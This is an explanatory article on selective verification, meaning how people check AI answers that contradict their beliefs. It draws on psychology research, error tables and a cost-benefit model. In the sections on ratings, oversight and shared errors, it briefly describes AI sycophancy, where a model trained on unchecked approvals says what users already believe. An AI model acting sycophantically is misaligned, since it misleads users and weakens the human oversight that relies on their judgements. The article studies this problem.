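# Selective verification: how users check AI answers that contradict their beliefs

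## What it means to check, accept or override an AI answer

Selective verification is the habit of checking an AI system's answers more often or more thoroughly when they contradict what the user already believes than when they agree with it. Chatbots can answer faster than users can look things up, so users check only some answers. If they mainly check the ones that contradict their beliefs, the errors they miss will tend to be ones they already believed. This matters beyond the individual user because developers train AI models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and lawmakers rely on human overseers to catch a system's mistakes.

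A traveller might believe that she needs no visa for a three-week trip and ask a chatbot to make sure. If the chatbot says she needs none, it has given an agreeing answer, one that matches her prior belief (the answer she held with some confidence before she asked). She perhaps feels a little surer, and books the flight. She could have checked the consulate's website first, but the exchange gave her no new reason to.

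Suppose instead that the chatbot answers that she does need a visa. Now she has two answers, and one of them is wrong. She might decide that the chatbot has confused the rules for her passport with those for another, and book anyway. She might accept its answer and apply for the visa. Or she might check the consulate's website and decide based on what she finds there.

Checking, or verifying, an AI answer means going beyond reading it to look for evidence of whether it is right, by opening a source, searching, recomputing a figure or asking someone else. Accepting an answer means adopting it as one's own final answer, and overriding it means giving a different one. People can accept or override an answer whether or not they have checked it.

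### Four steps from answer to decision

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with false answers from chatbots, such as those that airlines and hospitals offer. It separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification, and reliance (whether the answer affects the person's decision). To account for beliefs, it helps to add a step at the start, in which the user notices whether the answer agrees or conflicts with what they believe. The user then decides whether to check the answer, carries out any check, and accepts or overrides the answer.

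Users can notice that an AI answer contradicts their view only if they already have one. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for clinicians in the National Health Service, describes a workflow in which the clinician records an opinion before seeing the AI's output. If the two differ, the clinician knows at once. A clinician who sees the output first may never fully form an opinion for it to contradict. Similarly, a traveller who asks about visas with no idea of the answer may or may not check it, but her decision cannot depend on whether it agrees with her beliefs.

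Noticing a conflict with their beliefs is one of several things that can lead people to check an AI answer. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubts about a particular answer, because it is implausible, inconsistent or at odds with what the user knows, from doubts about a whole category of content, such as medical guidance or citations, that the user knows to be error-prone or risky. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), the decision to verify also appears to depend on how relevant the matter seems and how much harm an error could do. A traveller with a non-refundable ticket has good reason to check even an answer she likes. She may also doubt an answer but not check it because she is in a hurry or does not know where to look.

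Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification because a check can fail. The traveller may land on an outdated page and still believe the error. She may ask the chatbot whether it is sure, which is a weak check because the same system produced the claim. She may also search for "visa-free travel" and stop at the first result that suits her. Counting checks is therefore not enough to show that people treat answers that agree with their beliefs and answers that contradict them alike, because they may check both equally often but work much harder on one of them.

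The last step is to accept or override the answer. When the answer matches what the user already believed, accepting it and keeping their own belief lead to the same action, so someone watching the traveller book her flight couldn't tell whether the chatbot had influenced her.

### Why accepting less is not checking more

A low acceptance rate for contradicting answers does not show that users checked them. Suppose 200 travellers all believe that they need no visa. A chatbot agrees with 100 of them and contradicts the other 100, and nobody looks anything up. All 100 travellers in the first group accept the answer. In the second group, 40 accept it and 60 keep their original view. The acceptance rates differ even though neither group checked.

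In a second version of this example, 80 of the 100 contradicted users open the consulate's website, find that the chatbot was right, and accept its answer, while the other 20 ignore it. The gap in acceptance shrinks from 60 points to 20, and the share of contradicted users who check rises from zero to 80%. Someone who looked only at acceptance would conclude that the contradicted users were more vigilant in the first version, when none of them checked.

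Some of the gap in acceptance between agreeing and contradicting answers would exist even if nobody checked either kind. A person can accept an agreeing answer without changing her mind, but accepting a contradicting one means giving up a belief, and anyone who puts some weight on her own judgement will sometimes decline to do that. She may be right to decline, or stubborn, but in either case she need not have looked for any evidence.

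To learn whether people check AI answers, researchers have to record the checking itself. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of decisions people make with a language model's help, logs the links participants open and the searches they run, and measures agreement with the AI separately. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies in their review measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or verification. Decision time is a poor substitute for recording checks, because a person who takes longer over an answer that contradicts their beliefs may be thinking about it rather than checking it.

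Records of real conversations don't show what users check outside the chat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) sorts a user's next message into accepting, checking and challenging. In its example, a chatbot cites an official notice and says applications close on Friday. A user who asks where the notice says so is checking, one who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging, and one who moves on is accepting. Because these labels describe only visible acts, a user who opens the notice without mentioning it, finds that Friday is correct and carries on would count as accepting, although she has checked more thoroughly than the user who merely asked. Similarly, a message labelled as a challenge may be based on ten minutes with the notice or only on a prior belief.

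### Confirmation bias and automation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes. The bias affects both what people look for and how much weight they give to what they find. It is usually unwitting, so a lawyer who deliberately builds a one-sided case is not showing confirmation bias. People also test hypotheses in a one-sided way when they have no personal stake in the outcome.

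Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output as correct and neglect evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias: users overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice.

When an AI answer agrees with the user's belief, automation bias and confirmation bias lead to the same behaviour. The traveller accepts "no visa" without looking it up, and her behaviour doesn't show whether she trusted the chatbot or already thought so. If the chatbot contradicts her, automation bias would lead her to drop her own view and apply for the visa, again without checking, whereas confirmation bias would lead her to find a reason to discount the answer and keep her view. Health Education England uses "confirmation bias" only for the uncritical acceptance of agreeing output and calls the hasty dismissal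 of contradicting output "rejection bias". Both are confirmation bias in Nickerson's wider sense.

Researchers can easily confuse deference to an AI with confirmation bias. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Difference?* that people who always copy the AI also change many answers after it contradicts them and none after it agrees. The difference in how often people change their answers therefore cannot show that they prefer confirming information. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compare changes in confidence instead. Someone equally sensitive to evidence in both directions should lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gain after an agreement, so a large gain paired with a small loss would suggest confirmation bias. The comparison is cleanest among people who keep their original answer, because after a switch the confidence rating refers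 to a different answer.

Confirmation bias fairly clearly implies that people will check an AI answer less when it agrees with them. Rosenbacke's (2025) doctoral thesis on physicians who use AI for diagnosis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, applies the term to physicians who stop seeking information once the AI has confirmed their view. The implication for answers that contradict a user's beliefs is much less clear. Nickerson writes that people are more likely to try to discredit unwelcome evidence or explain it away. Discrediting an answer may take a good deal of research, while explaining it away takes none. Confirmation bias therefore predicts that people will accept contradicting answers less readily than the evidence warrants, but not whether they will check them more.

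### Where the errors fall

Whether a person ends up right depends on who was right at the start and whether the person then changed their answer. Rosenbacke named three possible errors. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) added a fourth error and the four outcomes in which the person ends up right, for a total of eight outcomes. In their names, "conflict" means the AI disagreed with the person, "confirmation" means it agreed, and "true" or "false" indicates whether the AI was right.

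| Starting point | Person keeps their answer | Person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI right | Correct | True confirmation error |
| Person wrong, AI right | **True conflict error** | Correct |
| Person right, AI wrong | Correct | **False conflict error** |
| Person wrong, AI wrong in the same way | **False confirmation error** | Correct |

Suppose the traveller needs a visa but believes she doesn't. If the chatbot tells her she needs one and she books regardless, she makes a true conflict error. This is underreliance, the rejection of right AI answers. If the chatbot instead agrees that she doesn't need one and she accepts its answer, she makes a false confirmation error. This is overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI answers, although it hardly feels like reliance to her. Now suppose she rightly believes she needs no visa. If the chatbot persuades her to apply for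 one, she makes a false conflict error, which is also overreliance. If the chatbot agrees with her but she abandons her answer anyway, she makes a true confirmation error. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations from the AI might cause this last error.

The table assumes a question with two possible answers. When there are more, a person's answer and an AI's can conflict even though both are wrong, as when a doctor and a diagnostic system name different diseases and the patient has a third. False confirmation occurs only when both give the same wrong answer.

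Both conflict errors come with a warning, because when the user and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, and a good check will show which. False confirmation, where both are wrong, has no such warning. To the traveller it looks the same as an exchange in which she and the chatbot are both right, and she may not learn of the mistake until she reaches the check-in desk. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, call these errors exceedingly difficult to detect. They are objecting to a proposal by the ethicists Kempt and Nagel to let an AI supply a physician's second opinion unless it diverges significantly from the physician's own. That rule sends disagreements on for further review but lets every false confirmation through. A user who checks only the answers that contradict her follows much the same rule, so she misses false confirmations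 however carefully she checks. She also counts each undetected error as a success for the chatbot, which harms her trust calibration, the match between how far she trusts it and how often it is right.

### Ratings and oversight

The traveller's reaction may also reach the developer. Companies collect people's ratings, comparisons, corrections and error reports on a model's answers, and use this feedback data to train or evaluate models. In one common design, a developer trains a model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its predictions as feedback to train another model. This feedback reflects what people approved of, whether or not they checked it. If they approve of unchecked answers because those answers agree with them, training can push a model towards sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user already believes or wants to hear. Partial verification bias can also distort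 error counts. It arises when people check only some answers and their choice of which to check is related to where the errors are. If users look for errors only in answers that contradict their beliefs, and report only the errors they find, the errors in agreeing answers are not counted.

The European Union's AI Act gives the same kind of judgement a formal role in human oversight. Its human-oversight rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stay aware of automation bias. The article does not mention confirmation bias. The Act applies only in part so far and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

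Checking an answer is harder when the system knows more than the person overseeing it. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are, for instance by having two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that such a judge will usually already have beliefs about the answer or the system. An evaluator may assume from the start that a model is highly competent and then read its answers as evidence of that.

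## Why a contradicting answer gets more scrutiny than an agreeing one

Confirmation bias predicts that people will resist an answer that contradicts them, but they can resist it without making any effort to check it. Long before chatbots, psychologists used medical tests, research reports and logic problems to study when people do make that effort. They found fairly consistently that people look harder at conclusions they don't want to be true. They have had more trouble showing that people also look harder at conclusions that are merely hard to believe.

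### Motivated scepticism

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez argued that people need less evidence to reach a conclusion they want than one they don't want. On this view, people still consider evidence, but they stop looking sooner when what they have found so far suits them.

In their best-known experiment, participants believed they were testing themselves for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. The experimenters told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, which was good news for one group and bad news for the other. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a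 newspaper article in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert describes the experiment.

Participants who got the bad news waited longer before deciding the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate. Repeating the test counts as checking because it provides new evidence, though weak, but listing reasons to doubt the result does not.

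In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence from cards that they turned over one at a time, stopping when they had made up their minds. The information was unflattering, and participants who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something better. Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, said that those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day". They stopped before they could reach any evidence in the student's favour, though they hadn't refused to look at it.

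### Criticising unwelcome research

People also criticise evidence more when it goes against an opinion they already hold. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one that seemed to confirm their belief and one that seemed to refute it. Both groups found the study that supported their view more convincing, and they preferred its procedures as well as its results. The quality of the methods can't explain this, because the experimenters varied across participants which research design went with which result.

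Lord and colleagues concluded that people take confirming evidence at face value and evaluate disconfirming evidence critically, but their participants judged material the experimenters gave them and had no chance to look anything up. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and think of more objections to them. In their model, an incompatible argument sets off a search of memory for material that might refute it. Someone can therefore scrutinise an answer at length using only their own memory, which is also where the prior belief came from.

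Lord and colleagues also reported that the two sides ended up further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. This result has not held up as well as the biased ratings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial issues, and found polarisation on capital punishment when they asked people how their own attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that genuine polarisation happens only infrequently after people see mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock (2020), who also repeated the 1979 experiment, found no such backlash in three large survey experiments. People seem able to judge unwelcome evidence harshly and still shift their views towards it.

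### Looking for the case that would refute a claim

An unwelcome claim can also change which evidence people want to see. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) showed this with a logic puzzle in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. In the puzzle's standard form, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people miss the 7, and only about a fifth solve the puzzle in a typical study.

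Dawson and colleagues replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with information for testing a claim that could threaten the student. They gave 44 students a questionnaire on emotional lability, meaning how strong and changeable a person's emotions are, and told each student whether their lability was high or low. Some students then tested the claim that every man with low lability in a group of monks and rabbis had died early, and the others tested the same claim about high lability. Each of the four cards stood for one man and showed either his lability or whether he had died early or late. To test the claim about low lability, a student had to pick the card showing low lability and the card showing a late death.

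The claim linked some students' own type to early death, and 46% of them chose the right pair of cards, compared with 10% of the other students. Nearly everyone in both groups picked the first card of the pair. The groups differed in how often they picked the late-death card, which could reveal a counterexample but which people usually overlook.

A second experiment, with 80 students, used stereotypes that the students supplied themselves. Of those who tested a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% picked the right cards, compared with 16% of those who tested one about another group. With positive stereotypes, the figures were 14% for people's own group and 20% for other groups. Greater familiarity with stereotypes about one's own group can't explain the result, since it would have helped with the positive stereotypes too.

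Dawson and colleagues think that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of one they don't. The first question is easy to answer yes to, because almost any claim has something in its favour. To answer the second, people look for exceptions. If a traveller hopes she needs no visa, the first question would lead her to search for "visa-free travel", and the second to search for cases in which travellers like her do need one.

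The groups were small, and the smallest had ten students. Dawson and colleagues also doubt that their successful students had learned anything about logic, or that they would do better on the version with letters and numbers. The students may have thought only that the claim couldn't be right, which happened to lead them to the correct card. They also didn't necessarily reject the claim afterwards. Dawson and colleagues report from their other experiments that people who dislike a claim usually come to accept it if the evidence turns out to be solid.

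### Selective scrutiny of believable conclusions

Nobody has much riding on whether some addictive things are not cigarettes. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used statements of this kind to test whether belief affects reasoning when there is little at stake. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. One of theirs, in slightly simpler words, goes as follows:

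- No addictive things are cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true in real life, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and there were also cheap cigarettes that nobody got addicted to, both premises would hold, yet every addictive thing would be a cigarette. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which sounds wrong but follows because some cigarettes are cheap and nothing addictive is cheap.

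Evans and colleagues asked students whether conclusions like these followed from a passage, and told them to assume the passage was true. The table gives the percentage of cases in which students accepted the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
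| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

People accepted believable conclusions far more often than unbelievable ones, a tendency known as belief bias. Validity also mattered more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the first experiment, people accepted unbelievable conclusions 46% of the time when the argument was valid and 8% of the time when it was invalid, while validity made no difference to how often they accepted believable ones.

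One explanation, called selective scrutiny, is that people accept a believable conclusion without examining the logic, and work through the premises only if the conclusion seems false to them. This closely resembles selective verification, because working through the premises is a way of recomputing the answer.

Evans and colleagues proposed this explanation, but their own evidence led them to prefer others. They recorded some of the students thinking aloud. If selective scrutiny were right, students who began with the conclusion should have gone on to the premises much more often when they found the conclusion unbelievable. The share who did so rose only from 27% to 31%, far too little to account for the differences in the table. Students who did consider the premises were still swayed by belief, more so when the conclusion was believable but invalid than when it was valid but unbelievable.

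Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, compared selective scrutiny with one of these alternatives, misinterpreted necessity. On that account, people don't fully grasp that a conclusion must follow from the premises, not merely be compatible with them. The conclusion about addictive things is compatible with its premises, so people who check the logic find the result inconclusive and let belief decide.

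### Better reasoning, or just a readier "valid"?

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) raised a more basic objection. They argued that people may reason equally well about believable and unbelievable conclusions, and are merely more willing to answer "valid" when they believe the conclusion. If they are right, the fact that people accept unbelievable conclusions less often is not evidence that they check them more.

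Their argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Suppose each argument strikes a person as having some strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two kinds overlap. The person answers "valid" whenever the strength exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average strengths of valid and invalid arguments, measured in standard deviations. Better reasoning raises sensitivity, while a greater willingness to say "valid" only lowers the criterion.

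Suppose argument strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones, so that sensitivity is 1. For unbelievable conclusions, a cautious person sets the criterion at 1 and accepts 50% of the valid arguments and 16% of the invalid ones. For believable conclusions, she reasons exactly as well but lowers the criterion to −1, and accepts 98% of the valid arguments and 84% of the invalid ones. The gap between valid and invalid shrinks from 34 percentage points to 14 because acceptance rates cannot exceed 100%, although it can look as if she has stopped paying attention to logic.

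In the extreme form of selective scrutiny, a person never examines the logic behind believable conclusions. Valid and invalid ones therefore seem equally strong to her, and she might accept 84% of each.

| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelievable conclusions | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| Believable, if only the criterion moves | 98% | 84% | 1 |
| Believable, if nobody examines the logic | 84% | 84% | 0 |

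Confidence ratings help distinguish these accounts. Researchers can apply a stricter criterion by counting an argument as accepted only if the person is very sure it is valid. If the criterion were all that had changed, a strict enough count would bring the acceptance rates for believable conclusions back to 50% and 16%. If nobody had examined the logic, the two rates would stay equal however strict the count, perhaps at 50% and 50%. Plotting the rates at each level of confidence gives a curve, and conclusions that people judge with equal sensitivity fall on the same curve.

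Dube and colleagues collected such ratings and found a single curve for believable and unbelievable conclusions. *The neural correlates of belief bias* summarises their work as showing that the usual statistical analysis was inappropriate for these data and that believability made people more willing to answer "valid". That would undercut decades of research that had treated the shrinking gap as a sign of worse reasoning.

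The 1983 figures fit a pure shift in criterion less neatly. Under the simple model above, the third experiment implies a sensitivity of about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. But the percentages pool results from different people and from problems of varying difficulty, which can distort the estimates.

Defenders of the older view replied with reanalyses, arguing that the curves are straight lines when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as in most of the older studies, and that belief does more than shift the criterion. Another approach avoids the criterion. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms side by side and chose the valid one, so a general readiness to say "valid" couldn't help them. Belief bias disappeared in the first two experiments. But when participants could see only one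 set of premises at a time, they again judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately.

A 2018 reanalysis pooled 22 studies with 993 participants, and allowed for differences between people, problems and studies. Sensitivity was almost identical for believable and unbelievable conclusions. That supports Dube and colleagues on average, but the average may combine two different groups. Part of the reanalysis covered 182 people from one study who had taken a short test of questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Those who got at least one question right had a sensitivity of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. Those who got none right had a sensitivity of 0.49 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.55 for believable ones. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, had already found that believability affected accuracy on complex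 syllogisms but not on simple ones. Extra scrutiny may therefore occur among people who are inclined to reflect, when the problem is difficult.

Even a clean shift in criterion has two possible explanations. People might set a lower standard for believable conclusions, or every believable argument might feel stronger to them. Both would produce the same acceptance rates. In *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) tried to distinguish the two, partly by showing believable and unbelievable conclusions to different groups of people. They favored the first explanation. Neither explanation requires people to look harder at what they disbelieve.

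Measures of what people do while they reason give more support to the scrutiny explanation. Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011), in *When logic and belief collide*, used response times to test a newer theory, selective processing, and their results supported it. An earlier experiment that tracked how long people looked at the premises also supported theories of this kind. In one version, people look for a way a believable conclusion could be true, but for a way an unbelievable one could be false. This resembles what Dawson and colleagues found with the cards.

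### Surprise and motive

An answer can contradict what a person expects, what they hope for, or both. A traveller who believes she needs no visa probably also hopes that's true, and a chatbot that tells her she needs one both surprises and disappoints her. Suppose instead that she expects to need a visa but hopes she doesn't. If surprise drives checking, she will check the welcome but unexpected answer that she doesn't need one, whereas if motive drives it, she will check the expected but unwelcome answer that she does.

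The difference between believing something and wanting it to be true matters here because selective verification concerns beliefs, while the clearest experiments concern wishes. It can also be sensible to check a surprising answer more closely, since an answer that conflicts with good evidence is more likely to be wrong, whereas disliking an answer is no evidence against it.

The enzyme test doesn't separate the effect of surprise from that of threat. Most healthy people don't expect to have a dangerous deficiency, so the bad news was also more surprising. The capital punishment study doesn't separate them either, because people on each side presumably both expected and wanted the evidence to support them. The lability experiment separates them better, because few students can have had a view on whether calm or emotional monks die younger, and which claim a student tested was a matter of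 chance. Some surprise may remain, since young people rarely expect to die early, but threat is the more natural explanation.

In experiments on the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's attitudes towards social groups, people considered a desirable result more valid when it was about themselves than when it was about others, and an undesirable result less valid. The last of the six experiments tested whether expectations or motives explained this, and found evidence for motives. It measured how valid people thought the test was, but not whether they checked it.

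Surprise without any obvious motive has some effect too. Dawson and colleagues cite earlier studies of the card puzzle in which people did modestly better when they had learned to suspect that a rule was false. In another study, people tested the claim that a drug makes its users immune to AIDS. The experimenters told them to try to falsify the claim and hinted that the manufacturer was disreputable. About 35% chose the right cards, compared with the usual fifth, but the instructions may explain part of the difference. The evidence for extra scrutiny is weakest for the syllogisms, which are the purest case of surprise without motive. Many questions that people ask chatbots are more like the syllogisms than the enzyme test, because the user has a belief about the answer but no strong wish for it to be true.

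## When checking only the contradicting answers is sound

Checking an AI answer because it is surprising may be a good use of a user's time. If the user and the AI are both usually right, a disagreement suggests that one of them has made a mistake, while agreement is some evidence that neither has. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each is wrong and how often they are wrong together.

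### When a check is worth its cost

A check takes time and helps only if it reveals an error. If an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cause a loss of *L*, accepting it unchecked has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. A reliable check that takes time worth *c* is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If *L* is ten times *c*, the threshold is 10%. For a traveller who could lose a $600 flight and who values the few minutes on the consulate's website at $6, it is 1%. A check that catches only half of the errors would prevent only half of the loss, so the threshold would double.

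Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, while the AI is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the AI is just as likely to be wrong on the questions she gets right as on the ones she gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 63, only the AI is right on 27, only she is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3.

The AI therefore agrees with her on 66 questions and is wrong on 3 of them (4.5%). It contradicts her on 34 and is wrong on 7 of them (20.6%). With a threshold of 10%, she should check the contradicting answers and accept the agreeing ones. She then makes 34 checks and accepts 3 wrong answers. Since each error is as bad as ten checks, the total is equivalent to 64 checks. Checking everything would take 100 checks, and accepting everything unchecked would be just as bad, since 10 of the answers are wrong.

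Selective verification is the best policy here only because the threshold lies between the two error rates. This is true when an error would be about 5 to 22 times as bad for her as having to do a check. Below that range she shouldn't check anything, and above it she should check everything. The traveller with the $600 flight should therefore check even an answer that agrees with her.

The calculation also assumes that she accepts the AI's answer whenever she doesn't check it. When they disagree, the AI's answer is her best guess, because it is right on 27 of those 34 questions. If she would otherwise keep her own answer, she has a 79% chance of being wrong and much more reason to check. But she could avoid most of those errors without checking, by accepting the AI's answer.

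Agreement is stronger evidence that the AI is right when a question has many possible answers, because two independent mistakes will rarely match. With five options and mistakes spread evenly over the four wrong ones, the AI would be wrong in 1.2% of agreeing answers and 25.5% of contradicting ones.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

Suppose the person and the AI are each as accurate as before, but are wrong together on 8 questions out of 100 instead of 3. This could happen if the AI learned from the same mistaken sources as the person, or if it is sycophantic. The table compares the two cases, counting an error as ten times as bad as a check.

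| Out of 100 yes-or-no questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| **AI wrong when it agrees** | **4.5%** | **10.5%** |
| **AI wrong when it contradicts** | **20.6%** | **8.3%** |
| Total cost if she checks only contradicting answers | 64 | 104 |
| Total cost if she checks only agreeing answers | 136 | 96 |
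| Total cost if she checks all answers, or none | 100 | 100 |

With shared errors, the agreeing answers are above the 10% threshold and the contradicting ones are below it, so she should check the answers that agree with her and accept the ones that don't. The difference in total loss between policies is small here, but it grows as errors become more serious. If an error is 20 times as bad as a check, checking only the contradicting answers gives a total loss of 184, while checking everything still gives 100.

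On a yes-or-no question, the AI and the person agree if both are right or both are wrong. Let *r* be the share of the AI's right answers on which the person is also right, and *w* the share of its wrong answers on which the person is also wrong. The rule reverses if *w* is greater than *r*. Agreement is then more common among the AI's wrong answers than among its right ones, so finding that the AI agrees should make the person trust its answer less.

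The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Let *w* be how often the person is wrong when the AI is wrong, and *r* how often she is right when the AI is right. An agreement multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by *w*/*r*, and a contradiction multiplies them by (1 − *w*)/(1 − *r*). Agreeing answers are therefore riskier than contradicting ones exactly when *w* is greater than *r*. With independent errors, *w* is 30% and *r* is 70%. With shared errors, *w* is 80%, because she is wrong on 8 of the AI's 10 errors, and *r* is about 76%. In this example the two rates are equal when the person and the AI are both wrong on 7.5 questions out of 100. At that point the AI is wrong 10% of the time whether it agrees with her or not.

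This condition can't hold for a person who is at least as accurate as the AI, provided both are right more than half the time. The AI would then be wrong in at least half of their disagreements but in less than half of their agreements. The reversal is a risk mainly for people who know less than the AI, and they also have the most reason to ask it.

Even without a full reversal, shared errors weaken the case for checking only contradictions, because they raise the error rate among agreeing answers. A user who never checks agreeing answers will also have trouble noticing these errors. The AI would agree with her on 76 questions instead of 66, but she could take that as a sign of shared errors only if she already knew how accurate she and the AI were.

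### Reasonable checks and skewed beliefs

The threshold applies to each answer separately. Philosophers have asked whether someone can be reasonable each time she looks harder at unwelcome evidence and still end up with beliefs skewed by the habit. Thomas Kelly partly defends such a person in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008).

Kelly distinguishes scrutiny from dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that since her belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so she ignores it. Kelly points out that her beliefs would then depend on which evidence she happened to meet first. If two equally reliable authorities disagreed, she would side with whichever she consulted first. Someone who scrutinises unwelcome evidence also suspects that it is flawed, but she looks for the flaw. If she finds one, she has a good reason to reject the evidence, just as good as if someone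 with the opposite belief had found it. A traveller who ignores the chatbot because she is sure she needs no visa is a dogmatist. If she instead checks the consulate's page and finds that the chatbot has quoted the rules for another passport, she has a good reason to reject its answer.

Kelly treats how much effort to spend on a piece of evidence as a practical question. The answer can depend on whether a person has a plane to catch, while how confident she should be depends only on her evidence. Kelly also compares ordinary thinkers with scientists, who spend far more effort on results their accepted theory can't explain than on looking for new explanations of results it already explains. Few people would call scientists unreasonable for this.

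However, the habit affects what evidence a person ends up with. She finds more of the flaws in unwelcome studies and thinks of more alternative explanations for unwelcome facts, which makes those facts weaker evidence against her beliefs. Kelly thinks she can still reasonably believe what her evidence supports, as long as she doesn't know that the habit has skewed it. Once she knows, she should become less confident in the beliefs it has favored. Kelly compares her to someone whose only informant about a man named Leopold passes on only the bad things about him. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until one learns what the informant has been doing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user who knows that she checks only contradictions should put less weight on the times it has agreed with her.

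Critics have challenged the defence even for people who don't know about the skew. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) argues that extra scrutiny is reasonable only if the evidence has a real chance of changing the person's mind. If she has already decided, she is no better than the dogmatist. A user who would keep searching until she found a page that supported her fails this condition, because her search could not change her mind.

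Emily McWilliams objects that people are responsible for flaws they would have noticed if they had cared to look, so a weakness in a welcome study counts against a person's belief even if she overlooked it. In *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, Westfall replies that this standard is too strict, since nobody who had missed even a subtle flaw could then hold a justified belief. Westfall suggests a minimum level of scrutiny for all evidence, above which it is reasonable to examine some evidence more than the rest, but admits to not knowing how to set it. Such a minimum would let users check AI answers that contradict their beliefs more closely, but not accept agreeing answers without any thought.

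Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, goes further than Kelly and argues that extra scrutiny can be rational even for people who know that it will skew their beliefs. Dorst's model is a word puzzle. A person sees a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, and has a few seconds to work out whether any English word fits. If she thinks of "planet", she knows that a word fits, but if she thinks of nothing, she can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed it.

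Suppose there is a 50% chance that no word fits, a 25% chance that one does and she finds it, and a 25% chance that one does and she misses it. On the standard view, if she finds nothing, she should be one-third confident that a word exists, because one does in 25 of the 75 cases where she finds nothing. Her average confidence after the search is then 25% × 1 + 75% × 1/3 = 50%, the same as before.

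Dorst argues that a string with a solution contains faint hints of it, so if there is a word and she misses it, she should be two-thirds confident that there is one, although she can't be sure that this is the right response. Her average confidence after the search is 25% × 1 + 25% × 2/3 + 50% × 1/3, or about 58%. She can predict that searching will tend to make her more confident that a word exists, but she also expects it to make her more accurate.

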